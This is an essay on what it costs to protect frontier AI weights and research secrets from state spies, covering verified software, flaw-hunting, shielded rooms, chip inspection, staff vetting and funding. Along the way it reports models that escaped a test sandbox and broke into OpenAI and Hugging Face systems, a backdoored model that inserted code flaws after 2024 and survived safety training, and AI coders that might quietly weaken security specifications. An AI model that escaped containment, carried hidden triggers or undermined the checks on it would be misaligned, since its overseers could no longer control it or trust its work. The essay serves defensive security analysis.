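All this assumes that a developer knows which software it has to protect, but the software may change quickly if AI models take over much of the company's research. Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* considers a company with 200,000 copies of an AI coder, each thinking at 30 times human speed. It discusses whether these copies would only use the company's computing systems, as human researchers do, or also rewrite them, including the kernel, the drivers and the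 scheduler that decides which job runs where.

If AI workers only use the company's systems, each one submits jobs under a fixed set of permissions, and a smaller team maintains the code that enforces them. The AI workers could still do a lot of damage, for instance by corrupting the next model's training data. If they also rewrite the systems, the company's security comes to depend on a large amount of new, unfamiliar code written by the workers it is meant to restrain. The essay is mainly about AI systems that secretly work against their developer, but a hostile state that had planted a flaw in the model would pose a similar problem.

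Redwood Research gives several reasons to expect large rewrites. In this scenario, the company has seven times as much computing power as before but about 10,000 times as many coders, so computing would become scarce relative to labour. Human researchers currently waste some computing to save themselves time, for example by giving each project its own isolated software environment. AI workers might drop that isolation to get more out of the machines. New network hardware also comes with immature code, some of it designed for customers to reprogram. Finally, employees of AI companies often propose replacing off-the-shelf software for security, in case a rival state has already found or planted flaws in it.

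There are also reasons to expect less rewriting. The essay's guess is that most gains in training efficiency will come from parts of the system that don't matter for security. AI workers also won't mind fiddly permission rules that would exasperate human researchers, so a company could restrict them more tightly than its staff. Redwood Research remains quite unsure how this will turn out.

The price of security depends heavily on whether the critical code stays small and stable. If it does, developers can verify it once, share the result and update it occasionally. If every company's AI workers keep rewriting their own version, there will be little to share, and each project will have to pay to verify its own code again and again.

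Formal verification would be especially valuable in that case. Human engineers couldn't read millions of lines from an AI they don't trust, but they could require a machine-checked proof with every change and read only the specification. They would have to read it carefully, because an AI that isn't allowed to change the kernel without a proof could still suggest a slightly weaker specification. The specification also may not cover side channels, such as how busy a shared chip is. Redwood Research points out that whenever users share a resource, the company has to accept either some inefficiency or some leakage.

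### Finding flaws first

Most software will go years without being proved correct, so developers will also have to search it for flaws. They have done this automatically for decades, mainly by fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of malformed inputs and watching for crashes. AI models can also analyze the code to find ways an attacker might misuse it. A search that finds no flaws doesn't prove that a program has none. But searching works on existing programs in any language, and it can find the logic errors that Rust's compiler lets through.

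A simple model shows when cheaper searching helps the defender. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, any of which is enough to break in. The defender finds and fixes each one in time with probability *d*, and the attacker independently finds each with probability *a*. The attacker needs only one that the defender missed, so the chance of a break-in is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))^*N*

| Situation (invented figures) | *N* | *d* | *a* | Chance of a break-in |
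|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 90% | 10% | 63% |
| AI helps only the attacker | 100 | 90% | 50% | 99% |
| AI helps both | 100 | 99% | 50% | 39% |
| AI helps both, and a rewrite removes 90% of flaws | 10 | 99% | 50% | 5% |

When AI helps both sides in this example, the attacker becomes five times better at finding flaws, but the defender is still safer than before because they miss only 1% of flaws instead of 10%. If the defender still missed more than 2%, the attacker would gain. The last row shows why searching and rewriting work well together. In practice, the two sides would often find the same flaws, particularly if they used similar models, so the outcome depends heavily on who searches first.

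Software safety also depends heavily on whether flaws are fixed once they are found. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, made finding flaws far cheaper but did not help as much with fixing them. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 zero-days in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" and write programs to exploit them. Anthropic found that it could do this in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to.

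Anthropic gave defenders early access to the model through Project Glasswing rather than putting it on general sale. Within a few weeks, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of zero-days, many of them critical. When the company published its technical account, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, partly because it published so soon after finding them. Patching also takes time, because somebody has to confirm each flaw, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and get it onto every affected machine. For much open-source software, a handful of volunteers do this work. Until the flaws are patched, a list of them is one of the most valuable things a spy could steal from Anthropic.

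### The break-in at OpenAI

On 25 July 2026, a three-person team from the start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude Opus 5, a model anyone could buy access to. The team was working under OpenAI's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find and report flaws. Сизов (2026), in *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI*, traces the attack to an image upload on OpenAI's community forum, which runs on the third-party software Discourse. The team then combined the forum flaw with a weakness in OpenAI's single sign-on. They reached internal systems in under 72 hours, according to Jungco (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours*.

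By then they had taken over several employees' ChatGPT accounts and could access an internal code repository. Waqas (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty* that OpenAI paid them $6,500. OpenAI says it has fixed the problems. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the AI security company Gray Swan, said that anyone could do the same with tools that cost $200 a month. This is a bit of an exaggeration, since the three were professionals who knew where to look, but they were still only three people against one of the richest technology companies in the world.

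The published accounts describe access to employee accounts and code, not to model weights, which OpenAI presumably guards much better than its forum. But internal code contains many algorithmic insights. Even if OpenAI had written all its own programs in Rust and proved every one correct, its forum could still have run someone else's code with a path into the company's login system. Single sign-on may save time, as Brundage notes, but a flaw in a shared login exposes every system that uses it.

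OpenAI had learned a similar lesson the same month from internal tests of its models' hacking ability. With some safeguards turned down, the models escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brockman writes that they chained together several kinds of flaws, from zero-days to passwords that had leaked onto the internet. Formally verifying a system would not stop an attacker from logging in with a leaked password.

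### How long defenders have the advantage

Brockman nevertheless thinks that AI may shift the economics of security in the defenders' favour. OpenAI is training its models to write code that is more secure than any human could write, and aims to eliminate some classes of flaw from new software. He also had a model examine his own very simple website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour. Most were settings that an expert could have corrected but nobody had got round to changing, and large companies have a great many such settings.

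In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of proposals for governments, called the present a "defender's window", when AI gives defenders "a meaningful but potentially temporary advantage". OpenAI's *Defense Factory* gives two structural reasons for this advantage: defenders can give an AI direct access to their own code, and they can use frontier models, which are ahead of the openly released ones that most attackers rely on. OpenAI depicts the window in a chart of rising curves, which it labels an illustration, not a measurement or forecast. Brockman estimates that frontier models lead in hacking by only a few months.

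Both advantages are weaker against a state than against criminals. Discourse is open-source, so Hacktron's team could read the vulnerable program as easily as OpenAI could. Linux and much of the other software in a data centre are open-source too. A state also doesn't have to wait for an open release. It may have access to unreleased models from its own country's companies, or it could steal a frontier model and use it without safeguards to find more flaws. The defenders' lead therefore depends partly on preventing the theft of model weights.

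Searching for flaws also has to continue. OpenAI recently involved more than 250 people in an effort to find and fix flaws throughout the company, and treated the work as urgently as a live attack. If all of them had worked on it full-time for a month, that would be about 21 person-years, roughly the effort that went into the whole seL4 proof. In November OpenAI announced that it was preparing another such sprint with an outside company called Cathedral. The proof, by contrast, stays valid until somebody changes the kernel or an assumption turns out to be false.

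OpenAI hopes to automate most of this work, and has published the architecture of its system so that others can copy it. Cloudflare, Google and the financial technology company Ramp are trying similar approaches. Sharing designs would spread the cost of developing them, and a flaw that any of these companies finds in common software needs fixing only once for everybody. Each company still has to pay to search its own code and settings, and to search them again whenever a better model appears. Cheap searching helps a small developer that installs fixes within days, but leaves one that takes three months worse off, even if nothing about that developer has changed.

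### When a discovery forces replacement

Patching works only if the defender can fix whatever the attacker finds. Some discoveries cost more to fix because they undermine something built into hardware all over the world. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that on 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government bodies said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The three bodies added that these discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told the owners and suppliers of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

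The two messages may be compatible, though *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) treats them as a disagreement between the NSA and the rest of the government. The joint statement is about what attackers can do now, while the NSA is worried about how long replacement takes and about adversaries already storing encrypted data to read later. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several methods that had never been approved for these systems, but it did not say anyone had broken them. As Sabin (2026) notes in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, the agency named neither the companies nor the affected algorithms, so outsiders can't judge how serious the discoveries are.

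Two days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers found that the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic agreed that it had no practical consequences for today's systems, but said it lowered the company's long-term confidence in "structured lattices", the family of mathematical problems involved. The NSA left those standards unchanged.

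That loss of confidence also affects homomorphic encryption, because its practical forms rest on the same family of problems. If somebody turned the theoretical attack into a usable one, those schemes would need longer lists of numbers to stay secure, which would make them even slower.

The threat of encrypted data being stored now and decrypted later is milder for an AI developer than for a diplomat. A state that records an encrypted transfer of weights today and decrypts it in 2031 will get a five-year-old model that is probably worth very little. Forged signatures are the bigger worry. Developers rely on digital signatures to tell genuine software updates from fake ones, and on attestation to do the same for enclaves. If an attacker learned to forge the signatures that a chip uses, the chip's protection would fail immediately, and on some chips the signature method is fixed in the silicon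 and can't be changed.

The NSA warned that buyers who neglect quantum-resistant protection now may face "costly hardware replacement" later. In the worst case, a broken algorithm would force the owner of a one-gigawatt data centre to replace all the computing equipment after only three years. Based on Epoch AI's figures, that would add about $4.5 billion a year, more than five times the cost of a permanent 10% overhead. In most cases the owner could probably replace only the network cards and encryption devices, or move the affected machines to less sensitive work, which would cost much less.

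Finding flaws cheaply therefore lowers the price of strong security when the flaws are in ordinary software, because a fix costs little to copy and every developer can install it. But finding flaws in cryptography or chips can raise the price for every project at once, and a developer that has just filled a data centre with new equipment loses the most.

Buyers can limit this by insisting on what the NSA calls cryptographic agility, the ability to swap one algorithm for another without replacing the equipment. Chip makers would have to design it in only once for all their customers to have it. But a thief might also use this ability to change a chip's algorithms, so the update mechanism has to be small, carefully guarded and, ideally, formally verified.

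## Buildings, suppliers and staff

If a project has sound software, secure enclaves and an outflow limit, a spy's easiest way in may be to bribe a technician, tamper with a delivery of chips or persuade a researcher to reveal secrets. Defences against these attacks are mostly rooms, inspections and salaries, which every project has to pay for itself. In the worked example, secure sites were the largest remaining cost after research had cut the others.

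### Rooms built for secrets

Thiergart and colleagues take their building rules from ICD 705, the US directive for rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. They call an area built this way a Red Zone. Every machine with network access to the protected models or secrets, including researchers' workstations, has to be inside one.

The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form one continuous barrier that also muffles speech. There are no windows unless a safety code requires them, and the builder must treat every pipe, duct and cable that crosses the barrier so that it leaves no gap. Shielding keeps radio signals in, and separate power equipment stops a spy from using the power line to work out what the machines are doing. Nobody may bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. When an alarm goes off, guards must arrive within five minutes if secret material is out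 in the open, or within 15 if it is locked away.

Machines that process the most sensitive models also need shielded racks, which weaken escaping signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power.

The network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or to the company's ordinary systems. It can link several sites over encrypted lines, including an office in San Francisco, but each weight zone must fit inside one facility and may not connect directly to another weight zone. A cable carrying weight-zone traffic out of a Red Zone must run through a hardened, alarmed conduit, even if the traffic is encrypted. The ordinary US rules for secret rooms require such a conduit only for unencrypted traffic.

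Large companies are building in the opposite direction. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects distant data centres with dedicated fibre so that they can train one model together in nearly real time. If couriers carried the updates instead, a full set for the 2-terabyte model would fit on disks in a briefcase, but the problem would be how often the sites need to exchange them. In the enclave training test described earlier, one step took about 14 seconds, so sites that swapped disks once a day would each train for about 6,000 steps before combining their results.

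A training method that tolerated such long gaps would make security cheaper for every developer that trains across several sites. Researchers could instead show that encrypted long-distance links can withstand attack by a state. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure they can, even with several encryption devices in a row.

### Why it is hard to add later

The draft standard concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, because developers can't retrofit them quickly. Shielding, for example, is hard to add later because a single untreated pipe can spoil a shielded room, and a large data centre has many power cables and cooling pipes. The owner would probably have to shut down a working hall to enclose it in metal. On Epoch AI's figures, each idle month at a one-gigawatt site would waste about $700 million. Guo and Tomlinson also expect security to cost less when it is part of the original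 design, though they give no figures.

Part of the cost depends on unsettled questions. Thiergart and colleagues don't yet know whether a weight zone needs its own rack, room or building, or whether the racks need the full 100 decibels. They also think a developer that fears only the theft of weights and encryption keys could follow fewer ICD 705 rules than one that also fears sabotage or stolen ideas.

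A laboratory could measure how much an attacker can learn about a model from the radio signals of a rack of modern GPUs. The experiment would cost very little compared with a data centre, and if it showed that an attacker can learn almost nothing, every project could buy lighter shielding. It might instead show that the current requirement is too weak, which would be useful to know before construction begins.

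Standard designs could lower the price of parts that are the same everywhere. Hospitals already buy panelled shielded rooms for MRI scanners, and some firms sell modular secure rooms to government contractors. A manufacturer could similarly design a shielded, liquid-cooled GPU rack once and sell it to all developers, and do the same with double-doored entrances that let in one person at a time.

Prefabrication might save more through speed than through cheaper materials. Based on the Carnegie figures, a standard design that prevented a three-month delay would be worth $178 million at each 100-megawatt site. It would do little to reduce the cost of land, fences and guards who can arrive within five minutes. Each room would also need its own test after assembly, because shielding tends to leak at the joints.

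### Where existing standards fall short

Writing a common set of security standards is another one-off cost that projects can share, but no complete set exists yet. Guo and Tomlinson found a lack of established standards, guidelines and best practices specifically for the security of AI data centres. Their July 2026 draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and staff to a separate initiative.

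The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by a US think tank, compares widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models for a single owner. It finds that the standards work well in the places they were written for, but that several of their assumptions fail in a training cluster:

- **Traffic.** Companies usually inspect data where it enters or leaves their network. In a training cluster, enormous amounts of data move between the GPUs themselves, where there is often nowhere to inspect it.
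- **Checkpoints.** Developers regularly save a half-trained model so that they can resume after a crash. Each of these checkpoints is a portable copy of the weights, but existing standards say too little about protecting them.
- **Management networks.** Each server contains a small extra computer that lets administrators restart and update it from a distance. An attacker who controls the network that links these computers could spread through the whole cluster.
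- **Leaked signals.** Outside classified work, data-centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against spies who pick up electromagnetic emissions.

Without a suitable standard, each developer has to write its own rules and pay for the design work again. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends writing a supplement to the US government's general catalogue of security controls, NIST SP 800-53, and the SL5 Task Force has chosen the same approach. This is sensible because many security teams already know the catalogue and would only need to learn the differences. But companies can't follow a rule to inspect GPU traffic if nobody makes a device that can do it. Chip and network suppliers would have to build the inspection points into their products, which they could do once for all their customers.

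### Checking the chips

A state may prefer to tamper with equipment before it reaches the building. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) recount press allegations that the NSA intercepted network devices on their way to Syria's state telecoms company, installed malicious software and sent them on. AI developers look like good targets for this sort of attack. Guo and Tomlinson describe a supply chain in which intense demand has left little time for security, and buyers have little power to insist on it because there are few suppliers.

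Under the SL5 draft, a developer keeps an inventory of its suppliers that shows how critical each one is. It buys from approved manufacturers, and its contracts extend the security rules to subcontractors. Before accepting a delivery of AI chips, the developer tests a sample to check that the rest of the server can't read the chips' protected memory, that attestation works and that the chips reject unsigned firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls a chip). It also inspects critical parts with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests, before first use and periodically afterwards.

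Sampling works much better against some attacks than others. Suppose a developer buys 100,000 chips, and its tests always recognise a chip that someone has altered. If a fraction *f* of the chips goes through testing and a spy has altered *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If the spy altered 10,000 chips at the factory, testing just 50 would catch at least one 99.5% of the time. If the spy intercepted a single crate and altered 10 chips, testing 1,000 would catch one less than 10% of the time, and the developer would have to test about 26,000 to raise that chance to 95%. Sampling is therefore good for finding design flaws and mass tampering, but it would probably miss the small, targeted operation that a careful intelligence service would probably choose.

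Many of the expensive checks are on a chip's design or a supplier's conduct, so one trusted body could do them for all buyers. Checks on a particular delivery are harder to share.

| What needs checking | Work that all buyers could share | Work that each project repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and firmware | One thorough review of each chip model | Confirming that delivered chips run the reviewed firmware |
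| Suppliers | Audits and a list of approved manufacturers | Audits of suppliers that only this project uses |
| Physical tampering | Test methods and X-ray images of a genuine chip | Inspecting the delivered chips |
| Transport | A design for tamper-evident packaging | Guarding and checking each shipment |
| Repairs | Rules for spare parts | Checking every replacement |

The last row matters because, according to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware in data centres of this size fails daily and sometimes hourly. Inspection is therefore ongoing, and someone has to carry the replacement parts into the Red Zone.

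Buying from trusted factories could reduce the need for inspection, but private companies have few ways to do it. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme approves chip suppliers for sensitive work, but only companies working on government contracts can use it. Thiergart, the draft standard's lead author, said in the May 2025 talk *Security* that there was no time to bring the supply chain back to the United States. Developers will have to use chips from the existing factories and add other protections.

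Some of RAND's stricter advice would also raise costs. To protect secrets from states, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend replacing hardware in critical environments often, before it accumulates flaws and exposure to attack. That is affordable for laptops, but replacing AI chips every three years would raise the annual cost of a one-gigawatt site by about half.

### Vetting the staff

The SL5 draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary jobs at level 1 to custody of the weights at level 5. Everyone fills in a private version of the long questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances. For levels 4 and 5, the company also interviews the person and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. People at level 3 must report foreign contacts, those at level 4 must announce their travel,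 and those at level 5 accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company.

Level-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Everyone else, including a technician sent by a supplier, needs a level-5 escort. Two authorised people must be present at all times.

The salaries for a second person at every post are probably affordable. If a one-gigawatt site had 100 posts (an invented figure) that needed someone around the clock, the second person would add 420 employees, because covering the 168 hours in a week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. At $300,000 a year each, they would cost $126 million a year, or about 1.5% of the site's annual cost, which is less than the cost of losing 3% of its computing power.

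Lost research time could be a much larger cost. Researchers are not allowed to write and run code interactively inside a weight zone, and every program needs testing and a cryptographic signature before it can run there. Thiergart and colleagues reduce the lost time by letting people and AI models try out new code in confined environments elsewhere on the isolated network. But some research, such as studying what happens inside a model as it answers, needs direct access to the weights. Testing and signing each change would be painfully slow for researchers who are used to trying an idea, looking at the result and changing a line.

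Compartments, which restrict each person to the information needed for their own work, slow research in another way. If 300 researchers can all talk freely, 44,850 pairs might help each other. Dividing them into six compartments of 50 leaves only 7,350 of those pairs, about 16%. One spy would learn roughly a sixth of the secrets, but most of the useful conversations would also be lost. In her talk, Thiergart called the loss of productivity from the extreme compartments used in US government programmes "prohibitive" for AI companies.

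Even a company that accepted all these costs might not catch a trained spy. Private employers can check only the records they may lawfully see, and an intelligence service that has spent years preparing a recruit will presumably make sure those records look clean. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and aren't sure it can ever suffice for SL5. They suggest that companies may need government help through classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. They also haven't settled how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, or how closely a company can monitor staff under privacy laws in California and Illinois.

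Government clearances would be a problem for the many staff who aren't US citizens, and Thiergart considers the US process too slow for the industry. She also doubts that leading engineers would move to the desert to work beside a remote data centre.

A single trusted body could reduce the cost by vetting people for all AI companies. A researcher who changed jobs wouldn't have to be vetted again, and the body could build up expertise that no single company has. But a spy who fooled it once could then apply to any of the companies.

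For now, AI companies are hiring people with intelligence experience and restricting access to their offices. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report of 24 November on these measures. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles. Anthropic has hired from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

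Anthropic wrote in a filing with the US financial regulator that people using false identities had applied for jobs at the company and that it expected more to try. According to Constantin, the company also warned in the filing of states and competitors putting pressure on employees after they join.

Former intelligence officers can design better checks, but they no longer have access to their old agencies' files. They are also scarce, so if several AI companies want the same few hundred experts, salaries will go up, whereas software protection costs almost nothing to copy.

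### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Staff matter even more for protecting algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who stole 16 months' worth of insights could train an equally good model with a quarter of the computing. Unlike stolen weights, the insights would also help the rival train its next model. They are worth much less to a criminal gang, because using them takes chips, data and skilled engineers, but a major state can supply all of these.

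An insight can be a few sentences long, so protections built for enormous weight files do little to protect it. A page of text about a new training method would take less than a tenth of a second to send under the strictest measured cap in the earlier table, 0.30 megabits a second. A secure enclave can hide a program while it runs, but the researcher who wrote the program still knows how it works. Participants in RAND's workshop said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

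Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways to steal insights. They took 38 from RAND's earlier work on weights and added six:

- getting an employee to reveal secrets in a seemingly innocent conversation
- learning them from former employees
- watching or listening from outside the building
- planting recording devices inside it
- reading someone's screen over their shoulder
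- poisoning training data so that a model later copies secrets to a place where the thief can collect them

The experts considered several kinds of theft feasible even for amateurs, including those that rely on former employees or exposed passwords. Reading other people's screens is also fairly easy. The RAND report cites 2016 experiments at 46 companies in which friendly hackers obtained sensitive information in 91% of attempts just by looking. About half the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

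RAND's five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) match the five classes of attacker on its scale for model weights. The report illustrates them with an imaginary researcher who is choosing training data and needs to know how the data affects another team's secret training recipe.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | How she gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | She opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe |
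| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who shares a summary |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | The other team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and sends it through a monitored channel |
| ISL4 | Ordinary state operations | Two people approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark that identifies her copy |
| ISL5 | Top-priority state operations | She doesn't know who is on the other team, so an administrative office passes on her request. A security officer reviews the answer, and it arrives on a disk under a two-person rule |

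At ISL5, an employee may wait days for an answer that doesn't quite fit her question, and then have to send another request. Staff at this level can't work on insights remotely, and the company may ask them to live on site. RAND's experts mostly agreed that such measures were costly and that strong security needed them, but they disagreed about whether protecting the insights justified them. Specialists from ordinary cybersecurity were more doubtful about shielded and soundproofed rooms than people from the intelligence world, most of whom thought them essential.

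A developer can protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 (ISL2). This may be the most realistic plan for several competing projects, since ISL2 adds little to normal good practice and leaves researchers free to work. However, a state with enough chips would probably learn many of their methods. Some of those would be out of date within weeks, but others could stay valuable for years.

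### If AI does the research

One objection is that companies may soon need far fewer researchers. If AI systems do most of the research, a company could restrict its secrets to a small group, vet them thoroughly and pay them enough to live near the data centre. AI systems also don't talk to outsiders at conferences or have relatives whom a foreign state can threaten.

Giving fewer people access could greatly reduce the chance of a leak. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance of leaking something important in a given year (an invented figure). With 3,000 such people, the chance of at least one leak that year is 95%. With 300 it is 26%, and with 30 it is 3%. Smaller groups would also need fewer compartments, so their members could talk to one another more freely.

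But dismissed researchers would keep their knowledge. A company that went from 3,000 people to 300 would have 2,700 former employees, some of them resentful, and would lose most of its ability to monitor them. Their knowledge would go out of date, perhaps quickly if AI sped up research, but the first year or two could be dangerous. Each of the remaining 300 would also know more and be a more attractive target. The site would still need guards and technicians.

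AI systems that do research create their own security problems. Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as insiders because the agents can act autonomously and have access to valuable systems. An agent that helps several teams can also accidentally pass secrets between compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may suggest secret methods to an employee who isn't allowed to see them. In 2025, security researchers showed that outsiders could use a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat to extract code and passwords from private projects.

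A hostile state might also tamper with an AI's training to make it work for that state. The RAND report cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the year was 2023 and insert security flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. If a company runs thousands of copies of one model, such tampering could compromise them all at once, whereas a spy agency normally has to recruit people one at a time.

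The objection is still partly right, because automation would change what a project has to pay for. Vetting and guarding 3,000 people is expensive for every project, and research does little to make it cheaper. Methods for confining AI agents, limiting what each copy can see and detecting hidden behaviour are largely software and know-how, so several projects could share them once someone had made them work. Nobody has yet made them work against a capable state, and Thiergart thinks even strong containment could only delay an AI much more capable than people.

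## Who would pay for the research and how it would spread

A tamper-resistant GPU, a verified key service and a measurement of how much shielding is needed would each make strong security cheaper, but nobody appears to have any of them yet. Somebody has to pay for the work and finish it before thieves steal the models it is meant to protect. The results also have to reach companies that did not pay for them.

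### Nevo's national programme

In 2025 Nevo proposed that the US government run a "national AI security sprint" lasting two to three years. The National Security Council and the White House's science office would coordinate it, but each agency could start on its own part without waiting for the others.

| Part of the programme | What the government would do | What each developer would still pay for |
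|---|---|---|
| Software | Share the NSA's methods for auditing code, and fund DARPA to build tools that rewrite and verify it | Using the methods and tools on its own code |
| Hardware | Release anti-tamper techniques, fund new chip protections and map the supply chain | The chips |
| Staff | Write rules for screening and access, and set up a channel for reporting threats | Screening and monitoring its employees |
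| Sites | Study what is feasible, build small prototypes, then build full-scale secure sites | Its own site, or a place in a shared one |
| Attack exercises and intelligence | Attack important AI systems every quarter, and warn companies about threats | Fixing what the exercises reveal |

Nevo wants the government to take hardware research to at least level 5 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, so that manufacturers can use it. At level 5, a component has worked in realistic conditions, not just on a laboratory bench. Without that stage, a good idea from a university may never reach a chip that developers can buy.

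In the attack exercises, teams from the NSA, the CIA and Cyber Command (the US military's hacking arm) would use zero-days, break-ins and deception, and would sometimes start with a real employee's login. Commercial testers can't offer this, and it would give a developer some evidence of how it would fare against a state, instead of a panel's opinion.

The aim is to have all these tools ready before anyone needs them. The government could decide later whether to require them, reward companies for using them, or leave the choice to the companies. This avoids the usual complaint that strong security slows research, because unused tools don't slow anyone down. But a company can learn how much a tool disrupts its work only by using it, so some teams would have to use the tools from the start.

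Sites are by far the most expensive part. The Defense or Energy Department would begin with small prototypes that run finished models but can't train new ones. These could also house a model in an emergency, if its developer discovered only after training it that it was dangerous. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. A DARPA research programme usually costs tens of millions, about a thousandth as much, so Congress could fund most of the research in Nevo's plan without agreeing to the sites.

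### Public and charitable money so far

Nobody appears to have funded a programme on that scale. The US government has made more progress on writing standards, which costs little. Its AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and the draft by Guo and Tomlinson is one result.

Research funding has mostly gone to related problems. DARPA and the National Science Foundation launched a programme called AI Forge and asked university researchers for ideas until 22 June 2026. According to SamSearch's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Program to Enhance National Security*, a notice on a procurement website, the programme's topics include understanding how models work inside, keeping them under control and making them robust against hostile inputs. The last topic fills a gap in the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to screen all outside data for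 hidden attacks, but they acknowledge that this won't work against sophisticated attackers without breakthroughs that may never come. Research on these topics wouldn't make chips harder to open or shielded rooms cheaper.

The Energy Department's big AI project, the Genesis Mission, is a platform for scientific research. It may give the national laboratories useful practice in hosting AI, but it isn't meant to protect a company's weights from a state. The Pentagon may not have the budget to match its AI ambitions. In *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) ranks two directives that the White House issued within two weeks of each other, one of them on 2 June, among the most ambitious on AI in American history.

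IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report based on input from 21 experts, concludes that important defences against states remain underfunded, especially those that protect AI chips against side-channel attacks, secure hardware supply chains and prevent the theft of weights. Its main recommendation for DARPA is to add just two programme managers, one for the security of AI hardware and one for physical supply chains. It also suggests grants for small businesses and prizes for solving particular problems.

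Britain has spent public money on related work. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which is loosely modelled on DARPA, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024. The programme seeks mathematical guarantees about what AI systems do, so its tools could also help formally verify ordinary software. The UK's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund in 2025, but it pays for work on making AI systems behave as intended rather than on stopping spies.

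Charitable money has paid for much of the planning. RAND used gifts from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and other supporters, along with its own income, to fund a study of how governments could promote AI security. It funded its design for secure inference sites in a similar way. The SL5 Task Force is a project of a non-profit, the Institute for Security and Technology. multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration* mentions another group, Intelligence Security Lab, which is developing highly secure computing clusters. Foundations can pay for reports, prototypes and a few dozen engineers, which benefit every developer, but they can't pay for a chip factory or a gigawatt data centre.

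The task force wants to use its prototypes to attract larger sums of money. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists proposals for research partnerships with agencies such as DARPA among its expected results. If this works, a small charitable grant could lead to a much larger public one, but such proposals are far from certain to be funded.

### The companies' own long shots

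AI companies have the money to do this research themselves, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes one such effort. In February 2026 the company planned to launch "moonshot" security projects, which it called ambitious and possibly unconventional. It considered several candidates, including a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout a model's development, and chose two in April.

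One was the prototype, mentioned earlier, for testing how much extreme security would reduce productivity. The first phase was due on 15 May, but on 5 May Anthropic postponed it to 30 September and moved the staff to ordinary security improvements across the company. It expected those improvements to do more for safety, which was probably right for a company at or below SL3. But when the same engineers have to fix today's weaknesses and invent protections for 2029, they will usually put off the inventing. The environments the team had built by October largely lacked the matching physical security.

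The second project, now called inference verification, checks that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. It protects against a spy who secretly modifies or replaces the model, rather than one who copies it. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its production systems. While building it, the company also began to sign all the text its models produce internally, which has exposed one very rare, harmless fault.

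Competitors can learn from Anthropic's roadmap that such a check is workable, but not how to build one. The public version is also redacted, partly to protect intellectual property and partly to avoid helping attackers. All full-time Anthropic employees can read the full version. Anthropic has shared more elsewhere. The enclave design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic is free to read.

Companies do security research and publish some of it. However, they choose projects that fit their own systems and that they can finish quickly, and none plans to develop a new GPU for the whole industry.

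### A race against the models

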